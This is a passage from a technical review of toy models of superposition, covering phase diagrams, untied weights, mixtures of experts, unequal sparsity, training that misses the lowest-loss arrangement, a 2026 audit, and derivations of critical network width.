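Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer. In the original model, rotating all the hidden activations together doesn't change the output. A hidden ReLU removes this freedom, so individual neurons can be meaningful. At each sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, neurons went from representing one feature to representing several. The lowest-loss weights kept the same arrangement over ranges of sparsity, which resembles a phase change among neurons.

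A network that only copies its input doesn't need a hidden ReLU, and training tends to produce weights that bypass it. Elhage and colleagues therefore changed the task to computing the absolute value of each feature. They let features take values between −1 and 1 and trained separate matrices for compressing and expanding the input. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, and neurons represented multiple features when features were sparse enough. At intermediate sparsities, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain dedicated to one feature each.

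Dedicated and superposed representations therefore both still occur with untied weights, but this experiment changed several assumptions at once and did not vary one feature's relative importance. No one appears to have published an importance–sparsity diagram for a model in which untying the weights is the only change.

The collision errors calculated earlier settle the case of two rare features in one dimension. Let the hidden activation be h = x_1 − wx_2, with w between 0 and 1, and let the outputs be ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h/w). Each feature is then exact when it is active alone. When both are active, the mean squared error is w²/3 − w³/6 on the first feature and 1/3 − w/6 on the extra one. The loss is therefore

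p² [w²/3 − w³/6 + v(1/3 − w/6)].

Dropping the extra feature adds about vp/3 to the loss. When p is small, this is more than superposition adds for every v, so the dropped region disappears for sparse features. An unimportant feature gets a small input weight, which limits its interference, and a large output weight, which restores its full size. Tied weights prevent this because a small input weight also means a small output weight.

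Networks learn such solutions. In the absolute-value model, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that stored two features, with input weights such as 2 and −1/2 and output weights such as 1/2 and 2. Another neuron suppressed the interference from the larger feature.

Untying the weights also creates a new jump. For v up to 1, the best value of w is (2 − √(4 − 3v))/3, which grows smoothly from 0 to 1/3. At v = 1, w = 1/3 and w = 3 both give a loss of 25p²/81, while the symmetric antipodal pair gives 27p²/81. As v passes 1, the extra feature's capacity, measured from the input weights, jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, without the previous plateau at 1/2. This result assumes that nothing penalises large output weights and that the hidden activation contains no noise, which a large output weight would amplify.

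The blog post *toy models of superposition what about bitnets* compares superposition at several levels of sparsity in ordinary ReLU autoencoders and in BitLinear networks, which round their weights to a few allowed values. The BitLinear networks seemed to show less superposition. Rounding need not prevent an antipodal pair, which needs only the weights 1 and −1, but a pentagon needs more finely spaced weights.

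### Other losses

The ordinary loss penalises a network for producing a nonzero output when a feature is absent. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein instead used a loss that scores only the active features. They spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings.

With this change, interference with an inactive feature adds nothing to the loss. In the two-feature model, even a linear network can then store both features with identical vectors, W = (1, 1), and reproduce whichever one is active alone. It makes errors only when both are active, so its expected loss is (1 + v)p²/3.

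Dropping a feature also adds less loss, because the network can always output 1/2, the feature's mean when active, for a loss of only vp/12. At v = 1, the linear network with identical vectors has a lower loss than this when p is below 1/8. The rule that linear networks gain nothing from superposition therefore depends on including inactive features in the loss.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause large errors. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against changes as large as 80% of the input vector's length.

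Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises assigning a low probability to the correct next token. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which uses weight decay to control the amount of superposition, reports that replacing squared error with cross-entropy does not affect how the loss scales. This result concerns only the loss, and no importance–sparsity diagram for cross-entropy appears to exist.

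### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which to use for each input. Many large language models use this design because it allows them to have more parameters without using all of them on every input. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested whether the phase changes still occur in small models of this kind. Each expert was a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights, and the router chose one expert per input.

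They used three setups:

| Setup | Features | Dimensions per expert | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |

They varied the last feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 3 and sparsity from 0.1 to 1. At each point, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss. The paper describes the importance factor both as a weight in the loss and as a multiplier on the feature's values, so it is unclear which they varied. The two differ because a feature with larger values also causes more interference and has more influence on the router.

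With one expert, the model is an ordinary dense network, and all three setups showed clear boundaries between phases. With more experts, most of these boundaries became gradual transitions. One expert usually specialised in the most important feature, and the experts that differed most from the dense network had much less superposition. In setup C, the last feature's vector grew longer as the number of experts increased, even where the dense network dropped that feature.

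Part of this change comes from having more dimensions, because Chaudhari and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of parameters used on each input fixed. In setup A, two experts have two dimensions in total for two features, so the network no longer has to drop or superpose either one.

Routing can then remove the jump, as a short calculation shows. Suppose both features are rare and each expert stores one of them. The network makes errors only when both are active, because the chosen expert loses the other feature. The best router keeps the feature whose loss would add more error, so it chooses the first expert when x_1² is greater than vx_2². The line x_1 = √v·x_2 separates the two cases. A router of this type can reproduce this line exactly, since its boundaries are straight and pass through the origin.

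As v rises, the line turns steadily and the network keeps the extra feature in a growing share of collisions. For v up to 1, that feature's mean squared error in a collision is 1/3 − √v/4, and it continues to fall smoothly beyond v = 1, so the lowest loss has no kink. At v = 1 the lowest loss is p²/6, half the loss of an antipodal pair in a single network.

Routing also changes the inputs each expert receives. At p = 0.3 and v = 1 in this example, the first feature is active on every nonempty input that reaches the first expert, while the extra feature is active on only about 18% of them. The sparsity on the diagram's axis describes the whole dataset, not the inputs to either expert. A gradual change across the diagram therefore does not show that an expert would change gradually if its inputs stayed fixed. Freezing the router while varying importance would test whether it does.

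Another small experiment also suggests that the router matters. Chaudhari and colleagues compared three models that differed only in their initialisation, each with two features and three one-dimensional experts. The model that sent every input to one expert had a loss of 0.08. The best model had a loss of 0.025 and used one expert for each feature when it appeared alone and a third when both appeared together.

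Setup B is a stricter test because its two one-dimensional experts still have only two dimensions in total for three features. The changes were still mostly discrete in part of the second expert's diagram, at sparsities between about 0.5 and 0.7, although the results were mixed.

Setup C with two experts showed a similar band, from a sparsity of about 0.48 to 0.7, where neighbouring points alternated between dropped, superposed and dedicated. Dense networks did not show this pattern. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the competing representations have similar losses in this band. If so, the band is poor evidence for a continuous transition, because distinct solutions also have similar losses near a first-order boundary.

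Training may also have produced the mixture. Losses varied more between neighbouring points as the number of experts grew, even when only the best of ten runs was used, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Expert labels are also arbitrary, so if the first expert at one point does what the second expert does at the next, a map of one expert will look mixed even though the networks behave alike.

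The router may have received little useful training. The model as described rescales the output weights of the chosen experts to add up to 1. With one chosen expert, that weight is always 1, so the reconstruction loss gives the router no gradient. Only an added penalty for unequal use of the experts could then train it. Chaudhari and colleagues say they used this penalty for the phase diagrams, but they also say, in their list of limitations, that the experiments had none. In separate experiments, which features each expert stored depended strongly on the router's initial weights.

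They also compared models with equal total size. With 100 features, a dense network with 20 dimensions represented more features per dimension than mixtures of 4, 10 or 20 experts, and adding experts lowered the number further. Larger total size therefore cannot be the only reason for reduced superposition. The dense network had the lowest loss at every sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Because all features were equally important, this comparison does not test for a jump as importance varies.

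### Features with unequal sparsity

The original diagrams use one sparsity for all features. If the first feature is active with probability p_1 and the extra feature with probability p_2, their antipodal pair costs (1 + v)p_1p_2/6. Comparing this with v(p_2/3 − p_2²/4), the cost of dropping the extra feature, shows that sharing is better when

p_1 < v(4 − 3p_2)/(2 + 2v).

For a very rare extra feature, the condition is approximately p_1 < 2v/(1 + v), which does not involve p_2. Whether to share or drop such a feature depends on how often its partner is active. A diagram with a single sparsity axis can't show this, because both probabilities change together along that axis.

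Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, trained autoencoders to represent five features of unequal sparsity in two dimensions, using eight random seeds for each of four cases. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they received dedicated directions and the less important ones shared directions. When the most important features were the rarest, every represented feature was superposed. This fits the pair formula, since a frequent feature collides with any partner more often than a rare one does. Randomly assigned sparsities gave intermediate results.

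None of these networks represented all five features. They represented at most four, and often about three. Jain then trained networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions and measured the Frobenius norm of W. The square of this norm is the sum of the squared lengths |W_i|², a rough count of represented features:

| Sparsity | Norm of W | Norm squared |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.55 | 57 |
| Important features most frequent | 4.98 | 25 |
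| Important features rarest | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random | 5.75 | 33 |
| Unequal, with equal importance | 6.43 | 41 |

Jain concludes that networks will most likely always represent more features when sparsity is uniform. The comparison does not establish this, because average sparsity may also have differed between the cases, and networks can represent more features when the features are sparser.

When all features were equally important, the networks unexpectedly dropped the few most frequent ones. One commenter suggested that these take up the most room. Another, Jake Ward, suggested that the network uses its bias to store a feature that is nearly always active. Jain replied that the networks had not dropped the most frequent features when importance varied.

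A simple example is consistent with both explanations. In it, a model has one dimension for three equally important features, which are active with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is 0.155 if the model stores only the most frequent feature, and 0.1675 if it pairs that feature with one of the others. Dropping the most frequent feature and pairing the other two gives a loss of 0.1275, the lowest of the three.

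The bias already accounts for much of the frequent feature. Its variance is 0.0975, only slightly more than the 0.0775 of each rarer feature, and dropping it frees a dimension that the other two can share with little loss. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, however, it is best to keep the most frequent feature and pair it with one of the others.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, networks with 10,000 very sparse features also favoured frequent features and tended to drop the rarest. A rare feature's variance is nearly proportional to its activation probability, so dropping a more frequent one adds more to the loss. Jain's result differs because variance peaks when a feature is active on about two thirds of inputs, and then falls as the feature becomes more frequent.

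When some features are much more frequent than others, the boundary between represented and dropped features can disappear. The same paper describes networks in which the ith most frequent feature had an activation probability proportional to i^(−ε). For ε up to about 1, some features in narrow networks had vectors of substantial length, while the rest had vectors near zero. At ε = 2, vector length varied continuously across features, and the two groups merged.

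### Feature values and correlations

Elhage and colleagues chose uniformly distributed feature values for convenience and considered exponential and power-law distributions equally natural. No one appears to have published an importance–sparsity diagram for either alternative.

*Emergent phases of superposition* tests how the spread of feature values affects the critical width, the number of hidden dimensions above which a network represents every feature. Active features had a mean value of 1, and their distribution varied from fixed at 1 to uniform between 0 and 2. The critical width fell as the spread increased.

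Changing the distribution therefore moved this boundary in the same direction as in the two-feature model, where sharing remains worthwhile at higher feature densities when values are evenly spread than when they are fixed. Multiplying all values by the same number does not move the boundary, because the network can multiply its biases by that number and keep the same W.

Correlations between features change how often the features collide. If two features are active together with probability q instead of p², the antipodal pair has an expected loss of (1 + v)q/6. If they are never active together, this loss is zero, so the antipodal pair beats dropping a feature at every importance and sparsity. If they are always active together, q equals p, and at v = 1 the antipodal pair never beats dropping a feature.

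The blog post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* compares anti-correlated features with features that matter at different times, such as when a language model reads either comedy or tragedy. Half of the 20 features count towards the loss in one context and the rest in the other, but the feature values don't depend on the context. Networks with ten dimensions represented about 16 to 18 features with or without this switching.

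That result follows from the loss, because the context is independent of the feature values and the expected loss therefore depends only on each feature's average importance. The importance axis of a phase diagram can thus represent an average over contexts, provided the input contains no information about the context. When the author instead set the irrelevant features to zero, so that the two halves were never active together, the networks represented all 20 features. Features within the same half did not interfere with one another in these networks.

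*Emergent phases of superposition* also covers a weaker form of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more from input to input than it would for independent features. With an average of 20 active features, more variation raised the critical width, but the transition to representing every feature still occurred throughout the tested range. The transition would have to change in the extreme case where the features are either all active or all inactive, because a single vector could then indicate whether they are present.

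## Whether trained models reach the lowest-loss arrangement

A phase diagram can show either the arrangement with the lowest loss at each setting or the arrangement in which training ends. The lowest-loss arrangement depends only on the model, the data distribution and the loss function, while the arrangement at the end of training also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps. Elhage and colleagues' calculated diagrams estimate the lowest-loss arrangement from a short list of candidates, and their trained diagrams show the arrangement in which training ended.

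### How training can miss the best arrangement

When a loss surface has several minima, as some of McGrath's do, the starting point largely determines which one gradient descent reaches. Ivanov and colleagues show that arrangements in which features share dimensions evenly and use the whole capacity budget are stable under gradient descent. But more than one arrangement can be stable at the same setting, and a stable arrangement may not have the lowest loss.

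Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features and two dimensions on 1,000 examples, each with one active feature. Some runs started near a square of four feature vectors, and 400 others started from samples from their Bayesian distribution. The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus near polygons where the gradient is zero. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon and then corrected the bias of the dropped feature. Chen and colleagues saw no run go from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. They suggest this step may be possible but very unlikely at any moment of training.

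An arrangement's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If a fraction q of random starts lie in the basin of the best arrangement, k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. For q = 10%, three runs all miss it 73% of the time and ten runs 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to find it with 95% probability. Just past a boundary, a different arrangement becomes the best one. If its basin is small, runs can miss it, which shifts the measured boundary into the region where that arrangement has the lowest loss. If only some runs find it, averaging the runs blurs the boundary.

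A training run can also get stuck because a gradient vanishes. If a dropped feature has a vector near zero and a negative bias, its output is zero on every input, and small changes to the bias have no effect. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports that the biases of dropped features typically stay negative for this reason, instead of rising to the feature's mean. The added loss is negligible in that setting because the features are very sparse.

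The same failure could move the boundary between dropped and superposed in the denser parts of the two-feature diagram. If every run that dropped the extra feature got stuck this way, the boundary would be the one calculated earlier for a network without biases. At v = 0.5, it would move from p = 4/9 to p = 2/3.

Networks also learn rare features slowly. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) derives this for a network that has room for every feature and gives each one its own weight. The loss is a sum of squared errors in these weights, each multiplied by a factor λ_i that is smaller for rarer features. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, each error shrinks as exp(−ηλ_i t) over time t, so a feature with a tenth of another's λ_i takes ten times as long to learn. If training stops early, the weights for the rarest features are still close to their starting values.

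### The 2026 audit

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, gives an example of a misleading diagram. It trained ReLU autoencoders with 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. It used sparsities of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, with three random seeds for each combination.

The audit classified each feature by a dimensionality score D_i. Features scoring above 0.9 counted as dedicated, and those scoring from 0.1 to 0.9 counted as superposed. A feature scoring below 0.1 counted as dropped if its squared length was also below 0.1, and as "diffusely shared" otherwise.

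With 20 features in 20 dimensions, the loss can reach zero, but only if every feature has a dedicated direction. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared superposed at S = 0.95 and about 82% at S = 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature was dedicated at every sparsity and the loss was close to zero. According to the audit, a very sparse feature appears in few training batches, so a step count that is enough for dense features leaves sparse ones undertrained.

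The last overlaps may disappear so slowly because the loss rarely penalizes negative ones. About half the overlaps between random starting vectors are negative, and the ReLU zeroes out the error from a negative overlap unless both features are active. At S = 0.99, a given pair is active together on only 1 input in 10,000, so training gets very little signal to separate it.

With more features than dimensions, the audit found these average fractions of dedicated features:

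| Sparsity S | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.07. The change came at a lower sparsity with 40 features than with 80 or 160. This pattern appears in both the audit's numbers and its main text, although the table's caption gives the opposite relationship, that more features per dimension require less sparsity.

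The values of 1.00 can't literally mean that every feature had a dedicated direction, because 20 dimensions have room for only 20 of them. They come from the score, which the audit defines as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

Elhage and colleagues' definition of dimensionality rescales W_i to length 1 in the denominator. This version does not, so the two agree only when W_i has length 1. If WWᵀ is the identity matrix, as in the best linear network for equally important features, the denominator equals |W_i|² and every feature scores 1, however the network divides its dimensions among the features. The top rows therefore show that the networks behaved almost linearly, but not which features, if any, had their own directions.

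The same score explains why the audit found no dedicated or superposed features among 160 at S = 0.99. Every feature scored about 0.08, below the threshold for superposition, but their mean squared length was about 1.40, so the network had not dropped them. The audit describes this as a third way of sharing, in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others.

Multiplying the score by the squared length gives a capacity C_i of about 0.08 × 1.40 ≈ 0.11. An equal share of the 20 dimensions would be 20/160 = 0.125. The capacity of these features is above the 0.1 threshold, so they count as ordinary superposed features, packed about eight to a dimension. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would still fail with more than ten features per dimension, because an equal share would then be below 0.1.

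The network's loss in this case was about 0.136. Storing 40 features as antipodal pairs and outputting the mean of the other 120 would give a loss of about 0.40, so the denser packing is better than pairs. This doesn't show that training found the best packing, because the best packing is known for 20 features but not for this case.

### Two starting points compared

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis tested how much the result depends on the starting point. They trained 4,000 networks with six features and two dimensions, at ten sparsities from 0.426 to 1. Active features had the value 1, and every input had at least one active feature, so a sparsity of 1 means exactly one active feature per input.

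At each sparsity, 200 networks started from a hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, and another 200 started from a square with random noise added. The hexagon is the best solution at S = 1 because it has no error. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, its two neighbours' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero.

Hexagons had the lowest loss at every tested sparsity from 0.964 upwards, but the networks that started from squares seldom became hexagons. At S = 0.993, the best of these 200 runs ended as a pentagon with one feature dropped, and the worst remained a square. Picking the run with the lowest loss would therefore have given the wrong arrangement, because all 200 started near the same shape. A few additional runs suggested that the networks would have reached hexagons more often with a learning rate ten times higher.

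Many of the networks that started from squares also had features with near-zero vectors and large negative biases, and these features never recovered. Neubauer and Assis consider them the main reason for these networks' higher average loss.

The hexagon starts did better on denser data, even where a hexagon was no longer best. They generally ended close to the lowest loss found, and the best square starts reached similar values. But the hexagon starts were not fully reliable either. At S = 0.426, some ended with a loss of about 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for the best solutions.

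Between these extremes, the lowest-loss shape was a pentagon at S = 0.938 and a square at S = 0.811. At S = 0.892, both shapes occurred, and the loss varied more among networks with the same shape than between the two shapes. Experiments like this one can locate the switch between square and pentagon only to within a range of sparsities.

### Sharing neurons when there is room for every feature

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues study a ReLU autoencoder with at least as many hidden neurons as features. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. They call the sharing incidental because the network could reach a low loss without it.

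The model has no biases, and exactly one feature is active on each input. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute hidden activations (an L1 penalty). This pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero with equal strength, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Larger weights therefore grow while smaller ones shrink to zero, until each feature is represented by a single neuron, usually the one on which its starting weight was largest.

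Two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features keep the neuron. Each pair of features therefore shares a neuron with probability about 1/(2m), and the n(n − 1)/2 pairs produce about n²/(4m) shared neurons.

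Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed fairly well with this formula, which predicts about 64 shared neurons when there are 256 neurons and about 4 when there are 4,096 (16 per feature). *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that neural noise can have a similar effect to regularisation, such as an L1 penalty.

Two features can share neurons without having overlapping directions. Suppose they have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in a layer with two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal and each feature has capacity 1. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by directions, not neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that a layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

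In the model by Lecomte and colleagues, features that share a neuron form antipodal pairs such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with capacity 1/2 each, while other neurons remain unused. A diagram coloured by capacity would show them as superposed, just like features that have to share. The two cases differ in total capacity, which is less than m when sharing is accidental, even though some features have less than a full dimension.

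These networks reach the lowest loss. No two features are ever active together, so sharing a neuron causes no error, and arrangements with and without sharing have the same loss. One commenter on the post predicted that sharing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features were sometimes active together and training lasted long enough.

The L1 penalty is a reason to doubt that it would fall to zero. Suppose one feature in a pair turns by a small angle θ towards an unused neuron. The error from inputs with both features active falls in proportion to θ², but the penalty rises in proportion to θ because the feature now uses two neurons. For small θ the rise in the penalty is larger than the fall in error, so an established pair is a local minimum even when its features sometimes occur together.

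Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a similar dependence on training in networks with no L1 penalty. Their networks had 1,024 neurons and had to recover 512 features from a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but higher rates gave many more neurons that each responded to a single feature. Picking the run with the lowest loss therefore cannot settle which of these representations is best. Starting the biases near −1 produced mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate tested.

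### Checks on a measured diagram

A control with m = n takes little compute and has a known answer, so any apparent superposition in it indicates a problem with training or measurement. It should cover every sparsity in the diagram, since the audit's control failed only at the two highest. Even if the control passes, the same number of training steps may not be enough when there are more features than dimensions.

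Longer training is necessary for the phase diagram, especially near boundaries and at high sparsity. *Emergent phases of superposition* extended training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps and found no change in its results. Comparisons between shorter and longer runs should include the weights as well as the loss. When features differed in frequency, Jermyn and colleagues saw the number of single-feature neurons keep rising well after the loss had levelled off, because rare features contribute little to the loss.

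Repeating training with different seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. *Emergent phases of superposition* used ten seeds in several settings. The results varied too little to see in its plots, so it used one seed for most other settings. However, all of its networks started with random vectors of length 1 and biases of zero, so their agreement does not rule out a better solution that this kind of start rarely reaches.

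To test whether a phase change is first-order, researchers can start networks from the arrangements found on each side of a boundary and continue training both across it. If it is, the losses of the two groups should cross at the true boundary, as they did for the pentagons and pairs that Elhage and colleagues trained. Researchers can also calculate the loss of a hand-built arrangement. If it is lower than the loss of every trained network, training has missed the best solution.

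Selecting the lowest-loss run at each point brings a measured diagram closer to the optimal one if the losses are accurate enough to rank the runs. At the boundary between dropped and superposed features, the loss barrier between the two solutions was 0.7% high. Measuring the average loss to within 0.7% takes about two million random inputs if errors of similar size occur on 1% of inputs. Testing all runs on the same inputs reduces the noise in the differences between their losses, and computing the loss with an exact formula removes it.

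## Calculations and simulations with thousands of features

The jumps in the two- and three-feature models occur where the losses of distinct arrangements cross, so they don't require a large network. Other changes become sharp only in large networks. Suppose the fraction of features a network represents rises gradually with its width m, the number of hidden dimensions, then abruptly levels off at 1. With five features, this fraction moves in steps of 20%, so the rise would look like a series of jumps. With thousands of features and hundreds of dimensions, the steps are small enough to ignore. The end of the rise is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, as with phase transitions in physics.

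Having many features also simplifies the mathematics. When dozens of active features each add a little interference to an output, the total interference is approximately Gaussian. Its variance then matters much more than the exact angles between feature vectors, so a calculation can ignore the pentagons and triangles that these vectors form in small models.

### Partial and full representation

*Emergent phases of superposition* reports a transition of this kind in a ReLU autoencoder with n = 10,000 equally important features. In the main experiment, each feature was independently active with probability p = 0.005, so an input had E = np = 50 active features on average. Active features took values spread evenly between 0 and 2. The researchers varied the width and measured the length of every feature's vector after training.

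In narrow networks, the lengths of the feature vectors fell into two groups, one near zero and one of order 1, although the features were statistically identical. Lengths varied little within either group, and the biases split in the same way. This pattern is partial representation. In wide networks, all the vectors had nearly the same length, which is full representation. The critical width m* is the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group.

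The researchers counted the represented features with the formula

r = (Σ_i |W_i|²)² / Σ_i |W_i|⁴.

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. The fraction r/n rose continuously to 1 as the networks became wider, and then stayed there.

Partial representation still involves superposition, since r was greater than m at every width. Giving m features dedicated directions and dropping the rest is never optimal for a network of this kind. As in the two-feature model, pairing a dropped feature with a dedicated one lowers the loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.005, the two features are so rarely active together that the pairing removes about 200 times as much error as it adds.

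Independent, sparse and equally important features are either superposed or dropped, and the dedicated region seen in the phase diagrams of small models disappears.

### Deriving the critical width

The critical width follows from comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from representing it, which is caused by crosstalk (the combined interference from all active features). Dropping a feature gives an error of about 4p/3, the feature's mean square, at any width. Crosstalk decreases with width, so in a wide enough network, representing every feature gives the lower error.

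Suppose that all n features have vectors of length close to 1. The squared inner products of n unit vectors in m dimensions, including each vector with itself, add up to at least n²/m. The average squared overlap between two different vectors is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), a limit called the Welch bound, which is close to 1/m when m is much smaller than n. With E active features of mean square 4/3, the crosstalk on each output has a variance of about

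σ² = 4E/(3m).

Most features are inactive on any given input, so the network needs a negative bias, −βσ, to keep crosstalk from producing false outputs. The remaining error from crosstalk falls roughly as exp(−β²/2). The bias also lowers the outputs of active features, but these are only a fraction p = E/n of all features. Balancing the two errors gives β² ≈ 2 log(n/E), where log is the natural logarithm.

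Slightly longer vectors can offset part of this bias. They restore the average output of an active feature but make large values too large and leave small ones too small. For values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the remaining mean squared error is β²σ²/4. Since a feature is active with probability p, representing it costs about

p × β²σ²/4 = (2p/3) × (E/m) × log(n/E).

This equals the cost of dropping a feature, 4p/3, when m is half of E log(n/E). The actual transition comes at twice that width, because each additional represented feature also causes crosstalk on all the others. If the network represents a fraction ρ = r/n of the features, the average loss per feature is approximately

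L = (4p/3) × [ρ² E log(n/E)/(2m) + 1 − ρ].

The minimum is at ρ = m/(E log(n/E)), or at ρ = 1 if this exceeds 1. The network therefore reaches full representation at

m* ≈ E log(n/E).

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 50 × log 200 ≈ 265. For comparison, *Emergent phases of superposition* treats the features as fully represented at these settings when a trained network has 350 or more dimensions.

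The derivation gives a constant of 1 in front of E log(n/E) for this distribution of values, but this number is unreliable. The approximation assumes that crosstalk and the bias are small, but at the predicted m* the bias is about −1.6 for every E and n, which is larger in magnitude than the average active value of 1. In the general formula, the constant also increases with the variance of the active values, while the measured critical width decreases. A numerical version of the calculation that does not assume small crosstalk gives the correct trend.

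The dependence on E and n has better support. It requires only that the transition occur when the bias needed to silence inactive features is comparable to the features' own values. The researchers also trained networks with different values of E, and the transitions occurred at about the same value of width divided by E log(n/E).

Below m*, the formula for ρ gives r ≈ m/(p log(1/p)), which does not depend on n. A network with 100 dimensions and p = 0.005 would represent about 3,800 features, whether there were 10,000 in total or a million. About 19 of the represented features would be active on an average input. At the critical width, the number of represented features reaches n. The formula also predicts that r/m is the same at every width below m*, but in the trained networks it peaked around the transition. The researchers explain that a constant ratio would require n/E to be far larger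 than they could simulate.

### The loss on each side

Substituting the best ρ into the approximate loss shows what kind of transition this is:

| Width | Loss per feature |
|---|---|
| Below m* | (4p/3) × (1 − m/(2m*)) |
| Above m* | (4p/3) × m*/(2m) |

At m*, the two expressions have the same slope and both equal half the loss from dropping every feature. The rate of change of the slope jumps from zero to a positive value. The transition is therefore second-order by Ziyin and Ueda's definitions, unlike the crossings in the small models, where the slope itself jumps.

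When m is far below m*, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and it is close to 4p/3 and therefore proportional to E. Crosstalk accounts for most of the loss when m is far above m*, and the loss then grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m. At E = 50, the formulas give a loss of about 0.0067 for a very narrow network and 0.0009 for one with 1,000 dimensions. In the trained networks, the loss also fell slowly at small widths and nearly as 1/m at large ones.

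Although the fraction of represented features changes continuously, most individual features below m* still have vectors with length either near zero or of order 1. According to the approximation, each additional dimension lets the model represent about 38 more features. The features are interchangeable, so many different choices of which to represent give the same loss.

This differs from the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, where a single feature's capacity can grow gradually from zero, and from the sparse two-feature model, where one feature's vector jumps in length as its importance rises. A diagram of r/n can thus show a continuous transition even though a diagram of any one feature would show a switch.

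The two groups of vector lengths are the direct evidence for partial representation; the loss curve alone is weak evidence. The researchers also trained a variant in which all vectors were forced to have the same length, and another with fixed random directions that learned only one shared length and one shared bias. Neither variant can drop some features and keep others, but both loss curves bend much like the original model's.

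Physical systems usually fluctuate more strongly near a continuous transition. Across ten random seeds, the variation in r/n increased only slightly just below m*, and the relative variation in the loss had no peak nearby. The researchers did not try to locate the critical width precisely, and their runs establish its scaling better than its exact value.

### Unequal frequencies

A network needs more dimensions to represent all its features when some are more frequent than others. In the networks with activation probabilities proportional to i^(−ε), m* rose and the loss fell as ε increased, although the average number of active features stayed the same.

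Rare features explain the rise in m*. At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the rarest feature is active about 0.8 times as often as the average feature, and the most frequent one about five times as often. Dropping a rare feature adds less to the loss, but representing it still causes crosstalk on other outputs whenever it is active. As a network becomes wider, it therefore represents the rarest features last.

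The loss falls because the network can divide its dimensions unevenly. More frequent features received a larger share, which reduced the crosstalk on their outputs. With less crosstalk to remove, they needed a less negative bias and less extra length to compensate for that bias. An expansion around the equal-frequency solution correctly predicts the direction of these changes but overestimates their size, because it assumes small differences in frequency and these frequencies differed fivefold.

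### A large model with a jump

Large size does not make every transition continuous. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, studied a model in which the best arrangement switches abruptly between keeping a subset of features and mixing all of them. Each of its m hidden activations is only a sign, +1 or −1:

x′ = A sign(Bx)

The encoder B and decoder A are separate matrices. The n features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Shrinking the weights can make a smooth activation function nearly linear, but not the sign function.

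Trained networks ended in one of two arrangements. In the first, each hidden activation records the sign of one feature, and the network drops the other n − m features. Let a be the mean of |x| for one feature. If the network outputs α times the sign, the mean squared error on a recorded feature is

1 − 2αa + α².

The best choice is α = a, which leaves an error of 1 − a². Each dropped feature has an error of 1, so the average loss is 1 − a²m/n.

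In the other arrangement, the m rows of B are random orthogonal directions, and each hidden activation is the sign of a weighted sum of all the features. With many features, this sum is approximately Gaussian with variance one, and its mean absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The same calculation as before gives an error of 1 − 2/π along each of these m directions. The error along each of the other n − m directions is 1, so the average loss is 1 − (2/π)m/n.

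Keeping a subset is therefore better when

a > √(2/π),

whatever the number of hidden activations. For sparse features with values ±1/√p, which have variance one, a = p × 1/√p = √p. The threshold is then p = 2/π ≈ 0.64. Below it, mixing is better.

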